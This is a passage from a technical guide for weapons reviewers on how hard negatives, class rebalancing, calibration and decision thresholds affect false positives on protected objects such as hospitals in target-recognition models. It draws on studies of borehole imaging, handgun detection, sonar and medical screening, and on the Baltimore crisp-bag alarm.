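Liao and Yin decided against having people label look-alikes by hand because it is laborious and may introduce bias. Both objections are fair. People choose examples they expect to confuse a model, which may differ from the ones that do. But hand selection has an advantage over mining for rare protected objects, because someone with a health ministry's list can search for images of clinics instead of waiting for the model to encounter one.

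Hand selection also depends on what the selectors think to include. In *Classifying Objects in LWIR Imagery via CNNs*, Rodger, Connor and Robertson (2016) built a "false alarm" class from thermal images of things that commonly trigger detectors, such as cloud edges, bushes, branches and the corners of buildings. In their main long-range test, the model correctly rejected 2,696 of 2,831 false alarms, or 95%. They didn't test a model without the class, so its contribution is unknown. A model can also reject false alarms well and still misidentify real objects. In an earlier test, their model rejected 1,296 of 1,362 false alarms but classified 1,037 of 1,038 land vehicles as drones.

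Synthetic images could fill some of the gaps. A graphics program can show a hospital under snow, in infrared or with a collapsed wing, and the label is known without investigation. But a model may learn to recognise the graphics instead of the building. If every synthetic image shows a hospital, the model can correctly label all of them civilian just because they look computer-made, and may get no better at recognising real hospitals. Developers can reduce this risk by making synthetic barracks too, but the reviewer should still insist on a test with real photographs.

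Altered copies of real images are less risky, but they also add less. Wang and colleagues turned 93 look-alikes into 465 training samples by flipping and shifting them, which helps a model handle changes of position. The 465 samples still show only 93 stretches of borehole, which is another reason to count separate buildings instead of images.

### The borehole experiment

Wang and colleagues tested look-alikes at the site that supplied them and at two distant sites. Their model is designed to detect breakouts, places where stress in the surrounding rock has broken pieces off a borehole's wall. Grooves worn by the drill pipe, large fractures, and artefacts of the measuring instrument look similar in acoustic images. Earlier models, trained only on images that contained breakouts, often marked these as breakouts too.

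The training data came from six boreholes at an underground laboratory in Switzerland. Before flipping and shifting, it consisted of 135 samples with breakouts and the 93 hand-picked look-alikes. Wang and colleagues compared the new model with an earlier design trained only on breakouts. They tested both on four other boreholes: two at the Swiss site, one in Alberta and one under the eastern Pacific.

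| Test borehole | False positive rate, without look-alikes | False positive rate, with look-alikes | Breakouts missed, without | Breakouts missed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss site, CB1 | 48% | 14% | 10% | 2% |
| Swiss site, ST1 | 54% | 39% | 5% | 11% |
| Alberta | 46% | 47% | 20% | 10% |
| Eastern Pacific | 49% | 47% | 6% | 10% |

At the Swiss site, the false positive rate fell a lot in one borehole and moderately in the other. It hardly changed at the other two sites. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having taken all their negatives from one site, which probably didn't include the look-alikes found elsewhere.

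The difference between the two Swiss boreholes fits that explanation. The instrument produced the same pair of dark stripes in CB1 and in CB2, a borehole that supplied training data. The drillers also used the same kind of bit for both and a different kind for the other six. The largest improvement was in CB1, the test borehole whose look-alikes most resembled the training examples.

We can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the look-alikes, because the two models also had different network designs. For a cleaner comparison, a reviewer can reasonably ask a supplier to train one design twice, with and without the look-alikes. Image quality was also worse in Alberta and the Pacific, which could explain some of the disappointing results there.

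Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that discarded any mark without a partner on the opposite side of the borehole, because breakouts usually form in such pairs. This cut the false positive rate to between 3% and 28% in all four boreholes, including the distant ones where the look-alikes hadn't helped. It also discarded many real breakouts, raising the share missed to between 46% and 71%. Wang and colleagues accept these misses because a geologist can estimate the stress in the rock from some of the breakouts, while false ones distort the estimate.

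### Handguns, phones and other things people hold

Researchers who train cameras to detect handguns face a civilian version of the same problem, since people hold phones and purses much as they hold handguns. In an early study, *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning*, Olmos, Tabik and Herrera (2017) trained one type of classifier on four datasets. The test set had 304 images with pistols and about as many without.

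| Training data | Pistol-free images marked | Pistols missed |
|---|---|---|
| Guns of many kinds, against assorted objects | 191 | 272 |
| Pistols, against backgrounds including hands holding phones and pens | 11 | 206 |
| Pistols, in a set of 28 classes | 5 | 219 |
| Pistols, in a set of 102 classes | 6 | 207 |

False positives fell from 191 to 11 after the researchers added images of hands with phones, but they also narrowed the target category at the same time. Their first dataset counted tanks and rocket launchers as guns, and they blamed its poor results on that variety. The table doesn't show how much of the fall came from each change.

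All four classifiers also missed at least two thirds of the pistols. Olmos and colleagues then trained a different type of detector on 3,000 pictures of pistols in ordinary surroundings, treating everything else in each picture as background. It found all 304 pistols but wrongly flagged 57 of the images without pistols. Someone who compared only false positives would choose a classifier that misses most of the pistols over this detector.

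Olmos and colleagues examined the 11 remaining false positives and found that in most of them the detector had treated a white background as part of a pistol, because most of the training pictures had white backgrounds. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world. The snow in the earlier example of barracks and hospitals was another such shortcut.

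In *Object Detection Binary Classifiers methodology based on deep learning*, Pérez-Hernández, Tabik and colleagues (2020) found that their later detector confused pistols with phones, purses, banknotes and bank cards. They concluded that it was treating the way people hold a pistol as a key feature of pistols. They built a dataset in which each of these objects had its own class, alongside pistols and knives. Their best classifier on the full dataset classified 14 of 406 harmless objects as weapons. It misclassified none of the 123 banknotes, 5 of 115 phones, 3 of 64 cards and 6 of 104 purses.

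The paper doesn't report how often the same classifier would have made these errors without the look-alikes. Its headline result, up to 56.5% fewer false positives, comes from adding a second stage that rechecks the detector's marks. The detector had already trained on the look-alikes, so this result doesn't measure their effect. With a threshold of 90%, one version of the second stage raised the number of false positives in one video from 133 to 155.

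Other researchers have built look-alikes into their datasets from the start. *TYolov5* (2021) follows the advice of Olmos and colleagues and includes 2,199 images of people using guns or phones, with the hands, phones and guns all labelled. Because hands appear with both objects, a hand by itself is a poor clue to a gun. *CCTV-Gun* (2023) tags images that contain similar objects such as phones, so that researchers can examine the results on those images separately. A similar tag in a military test set would quickly show a reviewer how many of the civilian buildings are difficult.

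### The Baltimore alarm

On the evening of 20 October 2025, an AI gun-detection system made by Omnilert reported a possible gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Taki Allen, a student, had been sitting outside the school with friends after football practice, eating crisps. Police officers arrived, pointed guns at him and handcuffed him. According to The Baltimore Banner, Allen had put the empty crisp bag in his pocket minutes earlier, and the bag was all the officers found.

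It isn't obvious what the system reacted to. Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* reports that an Omnilert spokesman cited the lighting, the colours on the bag and how Allen was holding it. Allen said he held the bag with "two hands and one finger out", according to ABC 17 News. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and concluded that the bag wasn't the perceived threat. A later Baltimore Banner report quotes the finding that the alert was based on "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle".

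These explanations call for different hard negatives. If the colours on the bag caused the alert, photographs of crisp bags would help. If the hand caused it, photographs of crisp bags lying on tables would not help, and the developers would need photographs of people holding many kinds of harmless objects at that angle. The inspector general's explanation closely resembles what Pérez-Hernández and colleagues had found in a different system five years earlier. The developers could check by photographing the same person in the same pose with a crisp bag, with a phone and with empty hands. If the system raises an alert every time, it is reacting to the pose.

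Some researchers deliberately give the model information about posture because it can help reveal a gun that is blurred or mostly hidden. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) reports gains from this approach, but it also shows a false positive caused by a person's pose together with an object in their hand, so the extra context can add errors as well as remove them.

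Safety staff had caught the Baltimore error before the police came. The timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) shows that they reviewed and cancelled the 7:04 pm alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. The inspector general found that 15 people had received the alert, and that anyone zooming in on the image on a phone could miss the cancellation message. An armed force that relies on staff to reject false marks therefore has to make sure that everyone who saw a mark knows it was rejected.

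The system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. These figures don't give a false positive rate because they don't include how many of the other alerts involved harmless objects, but staff were evidently cancelling or ignoring nearly every alert.

### How far the results carry over to hospitals

None of these experiments involved hospitals. They give fairly good reason to expect that training on look-alikes reduces errors on similar look-alikes from the same place and sensor, but much less reason to expect an improvement of any particular size or in another country.

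Handguns are an easier case in one important respect, because a phone and a pistol have different shapes and a sharp enough picture shows which is which. Some hospitals also differ visibly from barracks, by an ambulance entrance, for instance. But a school that moved into a former barracks may look just like a barracks from above, and then no amount of training will enable a model to tell the two apart from the image alone.

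In that case, adding hard negatives can make a model look better without improving its ability to tell the classes apart. Suppose no feature in the images separates the 100 barracks in the earlier example from hospitals. With four hospitals in the training set, all of these buildings score 0.96. With 200 hospitals, they all score 0.33. If the threshold is 0.5, the false positive rate for hospitals falls from 100% to zero, but only because the model has stopped marking any building of that shape, including the barracks.

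This is still better for the hospitals than being marked. But the armed forces will soon notice that the model misses barracks, and may respond by lowering the threshold to 0.3. The model would then mark all the hospitals again. An improvement that comes from real visual differences is more likely to remain after the threshold is lowered.

Sensor resolution can greatly affect whether a system rejects vehicles it wasn't trained to recognise. In *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997) kept two "confuser" vehicles, a Humvee and a truck, out of the training data to see whether their radar system would reject them as unknown. At a resolution of 0.3 metres, it rejected 438 of 499 images. At one metre, it rejected only 197 and identified 145 of the 244 Humvee images as one particular armoured personnel carrier. Software that sharpened the one-metre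 images raised rejections to 323. The system compared images with stored templates rather than using a neural network, but a neural network can't use detail that the sensor didn't record either.

The reviewer can test for this limit by showing experienced image analysts a mix of hospital and barracks images from the same sensor, with no other information. If the analysts can tell them apart, more hospital examples are probably worth collecting. If they do no better than guessing, it would be unwise to trust a promise that more data will solve the problem, although a model may occasionally detect something people overlook. The better remedy may be a different sensor, or a rule that the model's marks on such buildings never count as evidence of military use.

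Hospitals also vary more from place to place than phones do. The same phone is sold in Baltimore and Granada, but a clinic in a converted house looks like the local houses. The borehole results suggest that examples from one region may not help much in another, so the reviewer should give most weight to look-alikes from the region where the system will be used. Anyone can label a phone correctly, but labelling a clinic requires evidence from outside the picture, so each additional example takes much more work.

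### Real targets among the mined negatives

Mining hard negatives concentrates labelling errors. Suppose the pool of 9,900 supposedly civilian buildings contains five military ones that nobody knows about, or about one in 2,000. The model marks 95% of military buildings, so nearly all five will be among the 110 or so collected marks, where they make up about one in 23.

Checking the marks by hand should catch most of these, but automatic mining skips that step. In Liao and Yin's extra training step, detections with confidence between 0.2 and 0.8 count as negatives and those above 0.8 count as positives, whatever the object really is. A faint but real target with a confidence of 0.6 can therefore become a negative. A weapons reviewer would worry more about the opposite error, in which a hospital that the model mistook for a target, with a confidence of 0.9, could serve as a positive example.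 This rule is least able to correct the model's most confident errors. The rest of the training still uses the true labels, which limits the damage, and recall rose in Liao and Yin's experiment.

A reviewer can detect such problems from the mining records, if the developers kept them. For each round, the records should give the source and date of the pool, the number of marks for each kind of object, who checked the marks and on what evidence, and how many the checkers removed as real targets. If the checkers removed none in several large rounds, they may not have checked carefully. A reviewer can test this by rechecking a random sample of the mined negatives against independent evidence, as with any other labels.

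### More missed targets

Adding negatives can make a model less likely to mark anything. In the second Swiss borehole, the share of breakouts missed rose from 5% to 11% as the false positive rate fell. The thermal system of Rodger and colleagues put 163 of 5,146 vehicles, about 3%, into its false alarm class.

The reviewer needs the rates of false positives and missed targets from before and after the negatives were added, measured on the same test images. Developers may also have to recalibrate the scores after mining, because the same score can mean something different in the retrained model. If false positives fell and missed targets stayed about the same, the model probably learned a real difference between the look-alikes and the targets. If missed targets rose steeply among barracks that resemble hospitals, the model has probably just stopped marking such buildings, as in the example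 with 200 hospitals. The overall rate of missed targets could hide this, since the model may still find every runway and radar.

### Shortcuts through the region or the sensor

Hard negatives can introduce a shortcut of their own. Suppose that developers have 500 satellite images of barracks and add hospitals by buying 500 drone photographs from another supplier. The sensor now predicts the label perfectly, as the snow did. A model that relies on it may pass a test on similar images and then label every hospital in a satellite image as barracks.

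To look for shortcuts, the reviewer can tabulate the labels against the region, sensor, season, image size and supplier. If nearly all the images in a row have the same label, the model could use that row's attribute as a shortcut. A more thorough check is to train a simple model on this background information alone, like the metadata-only model for Functional Map of the World. The better it does on the supplier's data, the weaker an impressive test result is as evidence that the main model recognises buildings.

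The supplier can get the best evidence by breaking the pattern and testing the model on hospitals photographed by the same sensor as the barracks, in the same region and season. A fall in performance would not be unusual. In the handgun and posture study, every method compared did markedly worse on security footage with different lighting, camera angles and distortion.

### Gains limited to the look-alikes supplied

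A model may improve on the hospitals it has seen and still confuse boarding schools with barracks. The reviewer can check for this by asking the developers to leave one kind of look-alike out of the training data. For example, they could train the model with hospitals and schools but no clinics, then test it on clinics. If it does nearly as well as a model trained with clinics, it has probably learned something general about military buildings. If it does much worse, the reviewer should assume a similarly high error rate for any protected object missing from the training data. Leaving out a whole town or region tests whether the model works in new places, and might have revealed the borehole model's weakness before it was used in Alberta.

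Look-alikes can also lose influence as a dataset grows. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues (2025) started with 500 images, 50 of them harmless scenes. Their first model mistook a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer for guns. They then added 9,000 images with labelled guns, which cut the share of images listed as harmless from 10% to about 0.5%. The final model scored much higher overall, but they don't report how often it still mistook phones for guns. A weapons reviewer who receives an enlarged dataset should therefore recount the hard negatives and ask for the results on each kind of look-alike, even if the supplier has removed nothing.

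## Judging class balance and the threshold

Adding hard negatives to a training set also changes its class balance, the proportions in which the categories appear, and this affects what a model's scores mean. A building that scores 0.9 may have a 50% chance of being military in one town and less than a 1% chance in another. The model marks the building if its score passes a threshold, which somebody may have chosen without knowing either probability.

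### Why training sets contain so many targets

Targets are rare almost everywhere. In the invented town, one building in a hundred is military, and targets can be even rarer in real sensor data. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, a study funded by the US Navy, Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026) trained models to find man-made objects in sonar images of the seabed. Only 2,791 of their 336,298 training images, about one in 120, showed targets. A model that never marked anything would be right on more than 99% of those images.

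Developers therefore usually raise the share of targets by resampling the data. They can discard non-targets (undersampling), repeat targets (oversampling) or create artificial targets. SMOTE, the best-known method for creating them, makes each new example by blending two similar real ones. Developers can also leave the data unchanged and use class weights, which multiply the penalty for errors on targets.

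Discarding negatives also saves storage and computing time, often with little loss of accuracy. In *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021) prove that when positive examples are rare, the accuracy of a model's estimates depends on the number of positives, not on the size of the whole dataset. Developers can discard most of the negatives and lose almost no information if the rest still far outnumber the positives, but cutting them to equal numbers does lose information. The proof assumes very large datasets and a model of the right form, so it gives little assurance that a model will handle improvised clinics correctly, since random discarding could remove every example of them from the training data.

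### What rebalancing does to the scores

As before, let *s* be the score for a group of look-alike buildings and *q* the share of them that carry the label "target". If the developers multiply the penalty for each target by a weight *w*, the average penalty becomes

−*wq* ln(*s*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*),

which is smallest when

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *w* × *q* / (1 − *q*).

The weight multiplies the odds (a probability divided by its complement) by *w*. Repeating each target *w* times has the same effect, and so does randomly keeping one in *w* non-targets. If one building in 12 in the group is a target, the odds are 1 to 11. A weight of 99 raises them to 9 to 1, which moves the score from 0.08 to 0.9 although the model has learned nothing new about these buildings.

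In most experiments, rebalancing changes the scores much more than it improves the model. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, made 636 comparisons between SMOTE and no resampling, using 106 datasets and six types of model.

| Measure | What it rewards | Comparisons SMOTE won |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean | Finding targets and rejecting non-targets, at a fixed threshold | 83.5% |
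| F1 | Precision and recall, at a fixed threshold | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | Scoring targets above non-targets | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | Precision across all levels of recall | 34.3% |

SMOTE does very well on the first measure but no better than chance on the third, which doesn't depend on a threshold. With two strong types of model, tuning the threshold on the original data gave a better G-mean than SMOTE did. A supplier that reports only G-mean or F1 may therefore be reporting the effect of a moved threshold.

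Rebalancing also tends to damage calibration, the agreement between scores and real frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the buildings it scores at 0.2 are military. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained medical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, using three resampling methods that made the classes equal in size. Ranking got slightly worse on average, by 0.002 to 0.01 in ROC-AUC. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

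How much rebalancing harms calibration depends on the method. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the mean score and the actual share of positives within bands of similarly scored cases. Across five datasets, the error was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. On the most imbalanced dataset, with 70 negatives for each positive, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the size of the remaining training set, about 50 examples. But the comparison model's training sample was equally small and equally balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing.

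These three studies used tabular data, such as patient records, not images. The arithmetic of the odds also applies to images, but the size of the effect on a large image model could be quite different.

### Correcting a score for the real base rate

If rebalancing only multiplied the odds, a reviewer can undo it. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a building is military, given its image, are the product of two numbers. One is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at the image, which come from the base rate. The other is how much more common such an image is among military buildings than among civilian ones. If this second number is the same in training and in use, it cancels when we compare the two settings, which leaves

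real odds = score odds × (real prior odds / training prior odds).

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the same correction for medical models, which developers often train on more balanced data than a clinic will see.

Suppose a model trained on a set that was half military and half civilian gives a building a calibrated score of 0.9. The score odds are 9 to 1 and the training prior odds are 1 to 1. In the invented town, where 1% of buildings are military, the real prior odds are 1 to 99. The real odds are therefore 9/99, or 1 to 11, and the probability that the building is military is 1/12, or about 8%.

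The table below repeats the calculation for the garrison town, the original town and the town after most of its units have left.

| Score from a half-and-half set | 10% military | 1% military | 0.1% military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Nobody knows the exact base rate in a contested town, and it may change overnight. Repeating the calculation over a plausible range is safer than relying on one figure, and Flores and colleagues recommend evaluating models this way.

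A medical competition shows how much the base rate matters. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 teams that built models to spot early cancer in images of the gullet. Each model's threshold was set so that it found 90% of the cancers. On the full test set, where about 12% of images showed cancer, 32% of the best model's alarms were correct. When the organisers resampled the test images to one cancer per 100 healthy images, which is closer to routine screening, the figure fell to 3.5%. Only two of the 11 teams had explicitly recalibrated their scores after training.

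### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that each category looks the same in training and in use, and only the proportions differ. The departure of the town's units breaks this assumption because the civilian category now includes their old barracks. If the 90 vacated buildings look just like the 10 still in military use, a building of that kind has a 10% chance of being military. But a model trained before the move might score it at 0.9999, and the formula, which corrects only for there being fewer military buildings, would lower this to 91%.

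Hard-negative mining deliberately breaks the assumption by filling the civilian category with unusual buildings. Suppose 20 of the town's barracks and 10 of its hospitals look exactly alike, so a building with this appearance has a 67% chance of being military. A training set of 1,000 military and 1,000 randomly chosen civilian buildings would contain about 200 such barracks and one such hospital. The model would give every building of this kind a score of 200/201, which the formula would correctly convert to 67%. If mining then replaced other civilian buildings with more of these hospitals, bringing their number to 200, the score would fall to 0.5. The set would still be half military and half civilian, so the formula would make the same correction as before and return 1%, although the true probability would still be 67%.

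This error protects hospitals but also causes barracks to be missed. The opposite error affects the civilian buildings that the mined examples replaced. If the number of workshops among the negatives falls from 100 to 20, the formula overstates the odds that a workshop is military by a factor of five.

Wang and colleagues' theory of discarding negatives gives the exact correction for such cases. If developers keep a negative example with probability π, training inflates the odds for images like it by 1/π. When π varies from image to image, the correction does too, and no single ratio of base rates can replace it. Developers who recorded every π could undo the distortion. But developers often keep only the highest-scoring negatives, as Zimmerman and colleagues did with their top 5,000. The dropped examples then have a π of zero, which leaves the correction undefined.

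Artificial examples cause similar trouble. When Liu applied the base-rate formula to models trained with SMOTE, the calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu attributes this to blended examples changing what the rare category looks like, which is plausible, though Liu did not test it directly.

### Recalibrating on representative data

The usual remedy is to recalibrate the scores on examples that developers kept out of training and that match the place of use. Platt scaling converts old scores into new ones by fitting an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression does so by fitting a rising series of steps. In Liu's experiments, Platt scaling cut the error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025. But Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration could not fully repair the damage from resampling.

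Getting representative examples is the hard part. A random sample of 1,000 buildings from the invented town would contain only about ten military ones, and someone has to establish each building's status from outside evidence. High scores are especially hard to check. Showing that at least 99% of the buildings above some score are military takes a sample of about 300 with no errors, as in the label check, but the whole town has only 100 military buildings. Checking a larger share of the high-scoring buildings helps, provided the calculation weights each group by its actual share of the town.

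A calibration plot shows the result, with the model's score on the horizontal axis, the actual share of targets on the vertical axis, and one point for each band of scores. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the model overstates the chance of a target. *Calibrate*, a 2022 paper on a tool for drawing such plots, gives an example in which resampling made predictions of the rarer classes severely overconfident.

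An average calibration error can hide this. Zimmerman and colleagues found that mining cut the expected calibration error from 0.0116 to 0.0030, while the same number of random negatives gave an error of 0.0152, so mining doesn't always make scores less trustworthy. But only 431 of their 67,083 test images showed targets. A model that scored every image zero would miss every target and still have an error of about 0.0064, lower than the model's error before mining. Nearly all of the average comes from easy images that score far below any sensible threshold.

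Flores and colleagues point out that a model can support good decisions if it is calibrated near the threshold, even when it is badly calibrated elsewhere. The reviewer should therefore look first at the part of the calibration plot near the threshold and check how many buildings each point represents.

### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

Let *F* be the cost of a false positive, *M* the cost of missing a target and *p* the probability that an object is a target, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Marking the object has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because the mark is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Leaving it unmarked has an expected cost of *pM*. Marking is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to

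*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning*, a 2020 survey of such methods, credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a false positive is 99 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. Software often treats them as equally bad by default. In Google's *What-If Tool*, for example, the default cost ratio is 1.0.

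The threshold applies to the real probability, so a reviewer has to correct the model's score for the base rate before applying it. If a developer trains a model on a half-and-half set and leaves the threshold at 0.5, the model will mark buildings in the invented town that have only a 1% probability of being targets. That makes sense only if missing a target is 99 times as bad as marking a civilian building, though the developer may have thought of 0.5 as neutral. A cautious commander might choose the reverse ratio, which requires a real probability of 0.99. In this town, the raw score would have to exceed about 0.9999 to reach it.

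Few models can support such fine distinctions. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* describes an early (2010) classifier of malicious edits whose developers tried different penalties for wrongly flagging an honest edit. Once that penalty was more than 30 times the penalty for a miss, the best threshold on their validation data was 1, and the model was useless. A weapons review could reach the same result. If no threshold satisfies the chosen ratio and still finds a useful number of targets, the model isn't good enough for the task, and lowering the ratio so that it passes would be a poor response.

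A threshold chosen in one place may also work differently in another. Zimmerman and colleagues tuned their thresholds on validation surveys from different locations than their test surveys, and the share of test targets found ranged from 77% to 93% across their models. For one model, it ranged from 69% to 91% across three sensor platforms. Even with a threshold that found exactly 85% of the test targets, that model raised about 643 false alarms alongside about 366 correct marks.

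### Who sets the ratio, and whether it can express a legal duty

Every threshold on a calibrated score implies a cost ratio, even if nobody wrote it down. It is better to state the ratio openly, because lawyers and commanders can debate a ratio such as 99 to 1 more easily than a threshold such as 0.9999, and they may notice when a supplier's default implies a ratio they would never accept.

The ratio's legal meaning is less clear. The ban on attacking civilian objects has no exception for attacks that would, on average, destroy enough launchers to outweigh the mistakes. Proportionality doesn't create one either, because it covers only incidental harm from attacks on military objectives. But the duty to verify doesn't require certainty, so a lawful procedure can still produce some errors. A cost ratio can help in designing that procedure, but it can't establish that the remaining doubt about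 a particular building is legally acceptable.

One ratio is also too crude for all objects. Marking an occupied hospital is far worse than marking an empty warehouse, and missing an air-defence radar may matter more than missing a rented office. Each object could have its own threshold, but the system would have to identify which objects might be hospitals before it could apply the stricter one. The harm from an error also depends on what follows a mark. In a decision-support system, a false mark may take ten minutes of an analyst's time, if the analyst really checks it. In an autonomous weapon system, it may lead directly to an attack, so a threshold approved for decision support shouldn't carry over to an autonomous weapon.

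Another approach is to cap an error rate. For example, an army could require that the model mark no more than one hospital in 1,000, then choose the threshold that finds the most targets within that limit. *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition*, a 2009 paper on limiting the share of wrong marks, compares the difference between caps and costs to the difference between two schools of statistical testing, which use the same kind of rule but set its threshold differently. A cap seems closer to a legal duty, because finding more launchers can't justify exceeding it. But somebody still has to choose the number, and an overall cap could leave hospitals with a much higher error rate than other buildings.

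The developer shouldn't make this choice alone. A supplier has an interest in finding many targets during a demonstration, and engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk civilians should bear. The officials responsible for approving the weapon could sensibly set a minimum threshold after taking legal advice and reviewing the error rates. Commanders could then raise it for a particular operation, but would need fresh approval to lower it.

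### Asymmetric rules for buried munitions

Researchers looking for unexploded munitions use lopsided rules of this kind for a civilian purpose. In *A fully convolutional neural network to classify UXOs*, Lopez-Alvis, Heagy and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated electromagnetic measurements and tested it at an underwater site in Sequim Bay. For each point on the seabed, the model computes a probability for background, harmless metal clutter and each of five munition classes.

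The model sometimes detected objects where there were none, particularly near or between real ones. The researchers therefore treated any point with more than a 1% probability of being background as background, even if a munition had a much higher probability. They thought this rule was very unlikely to erase a real munition, because the background probability was always well below 1% wherever there was metal.

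For objects that passed this test, they used a rule that instead favours munitions. If the model's first choice was clutter but some type of munition had a probability of 25% or more, they classed the object as that munition. A missed shell can kill someone, which is worse than the time wasted on a needless dig. In a blind test with 17 munitions and 18 pieces of clutter, the system found all 17 and wrongly classed five pieces of clutter as munitions. Without the 25% rule, it would have missed one munition, because the model's first choice for that object was clutter.

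The researchers picked 1% because it cleaned up the map, and 25% because the two most likely classes tended to have similar probabilities at about that level. They didn't calculate the harm from each kind of error. They report no calibration plot, and they trained with focal loss, which changes what the scores mean, so a score of 1% may not mean one chance in a hundred. 17 munitions are too few to show that the rules are safe, since a method that missed one munition in ten would still find all 17 about one time in six.

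A target recognition model could apply the first rule by leaving a building unmarked if it assigns more than a 1% probability to "hospital". The building described earlier, with scores of 0.55 for "military" and 0.40 for "hospital", would then go unmarked. The rule would work only if the model had a hospital class and gave real hospitals a probability above 1%. An improvised clinic unlike anything in the training data might well score below that.

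### Records to request from the developer

The reviewer needs the class proportions at every stage of training, because a single figure for the whole dataset can be badly misleading, as in the sonar study.

| Stage | Non-targets per target |
|---|---|
| Training images as collected | 119 |
| Batches in the first round of training | balanced |
| Second round, with mined negatives | about 1.8 |
| Validation images | 99 |
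| Test images | 155 |

Using the first figure in the base-rate formula would give the wrong answer, since the model never trained on that balance. The record should also list any class weights, the loss function and the rule for selecting negatives, including the probability of keeping each one, if the developers know it.

The developer should state the base rate it assumed, the area and period it applies to, and the evidence for it. If the developer assumed none, the scores probably can't be used as probabilities. The reviewer can then ask what share of marks would be correct if the base rate were ten times higher and if it were ten times lower.

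Calibration plots should come from data that represents the area of use and played no part in training or recalibration. One plot should show calibration before recalibration and another after, both with the number of objects in each band and an enlarged view around the threshold. If only four objects lie above the threshold, the plot can't support a claim of 99% certainty.

The last record covers the threshold's value, whether it applies to raw or corrected scores, the cost ratio or cap used to set it, and the name of the person who approved it. If the reason given for the threshold is that "it gave the best F1", nobody weighed the harm to civilians. The reviewer should also find out who can change the threshold once the system is in service and whether the software logs each change.

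## Measuring false positives on protected objects

Records of the data, the class balance and the threshold suggest which errors a model may make. To measure how often it marks hospitals as targets, testers have to run it on examples of hospitals and count the errors. The measured rate depends on which hospitals they use, how many they use and what they count as one error.

### How an average hides the hospitals

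The model in the invented town marks 15% of the hospitals and 1% of the other civilian buildings. Suppose its developers add good hard negatives and bring the hospital rate down to 1%, with no other change.

| Hospital rate | Expected hospitals marked, of 40 | Other civilian buildings marked, of 9,860 | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | about 99 | 1.06% |
| 1% | 0.4 | about 99 | 1.00% |

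The danger to hospitals falls by more than 90%, but the overall rate changes by only 0.06 percentage points. The developers could have achieved the same overall rate by classifying five or six more warehouses correctly without improving on hospitals. A reviewer who saw only the overall rate couldn't tell which had happened.

Giving each kind of protected object equal weight in the average helps a little. If the rate is 15% for hospitals and 0.5% for each of nine other kinds, the average is about 2%, which still looks low. The reviewer therefore needs the group false positive rate for each kind and the number of objects used to calculate it.

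Even the hospital rate is an average. Suppose eight of the 40 hospitals occupy former barracks and all six marks fall on those eight. The rate is then 75% for hospitals in former barracks and zero for the rest.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one error, because a drone may film the same hospital for weeks. If the model has a 1% chance of marking a given hospital as a target on any one day, and the days are independent, the chance that it marks the hospital at least once in 50 days is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the same features mislead the model every day, the chance stays near 1%, but the model marks the same one hospital in a hundred every day. The error rate per image is the same in both cases. A more useful measure for distinction is probably the share of hospitals that the model marks at least once over a period as long as the expected operation.

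### Building an independent test set

Before anyone opens the test images, the testers should fix the model version, threshold and every other setting that the armed forces will use. They should also write down what counts as marking a hospital, for example any mark that touches any building on its grounds. If they decide this after seeing the results, they may be tempted to dismiss a mark on the hospital's laundry building.

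Next they choose sites that the developers did not use for training, hard-negative mining, calibration or setting the threshold. They have to split the data by place rather than by image, because a new photograph of a hospital already used in development is an easy test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, using footage for a system that looks for people lost in forests. They kept all the new sequences from each location in the same split, so no model could be tested on a clearing it had trained on. A weapons tester can check for overlaps by comparing coordinates if the supplier provides those of its training sites.

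The sites should come from the region of intended use and cover the seasons, sensors and states of damage listed in the coverage check. Many of the scenes should contain no target. Developers tend to collect pictures of targets, but most of the images a system processes in service will show places where there is nothing to attack.

People outside the development team should then add look-alikes. They don't need to know how the model works. Health workers and local architects, for example, may think of a clinic in a car showroom, which an engineer in another country probably wouldn't.

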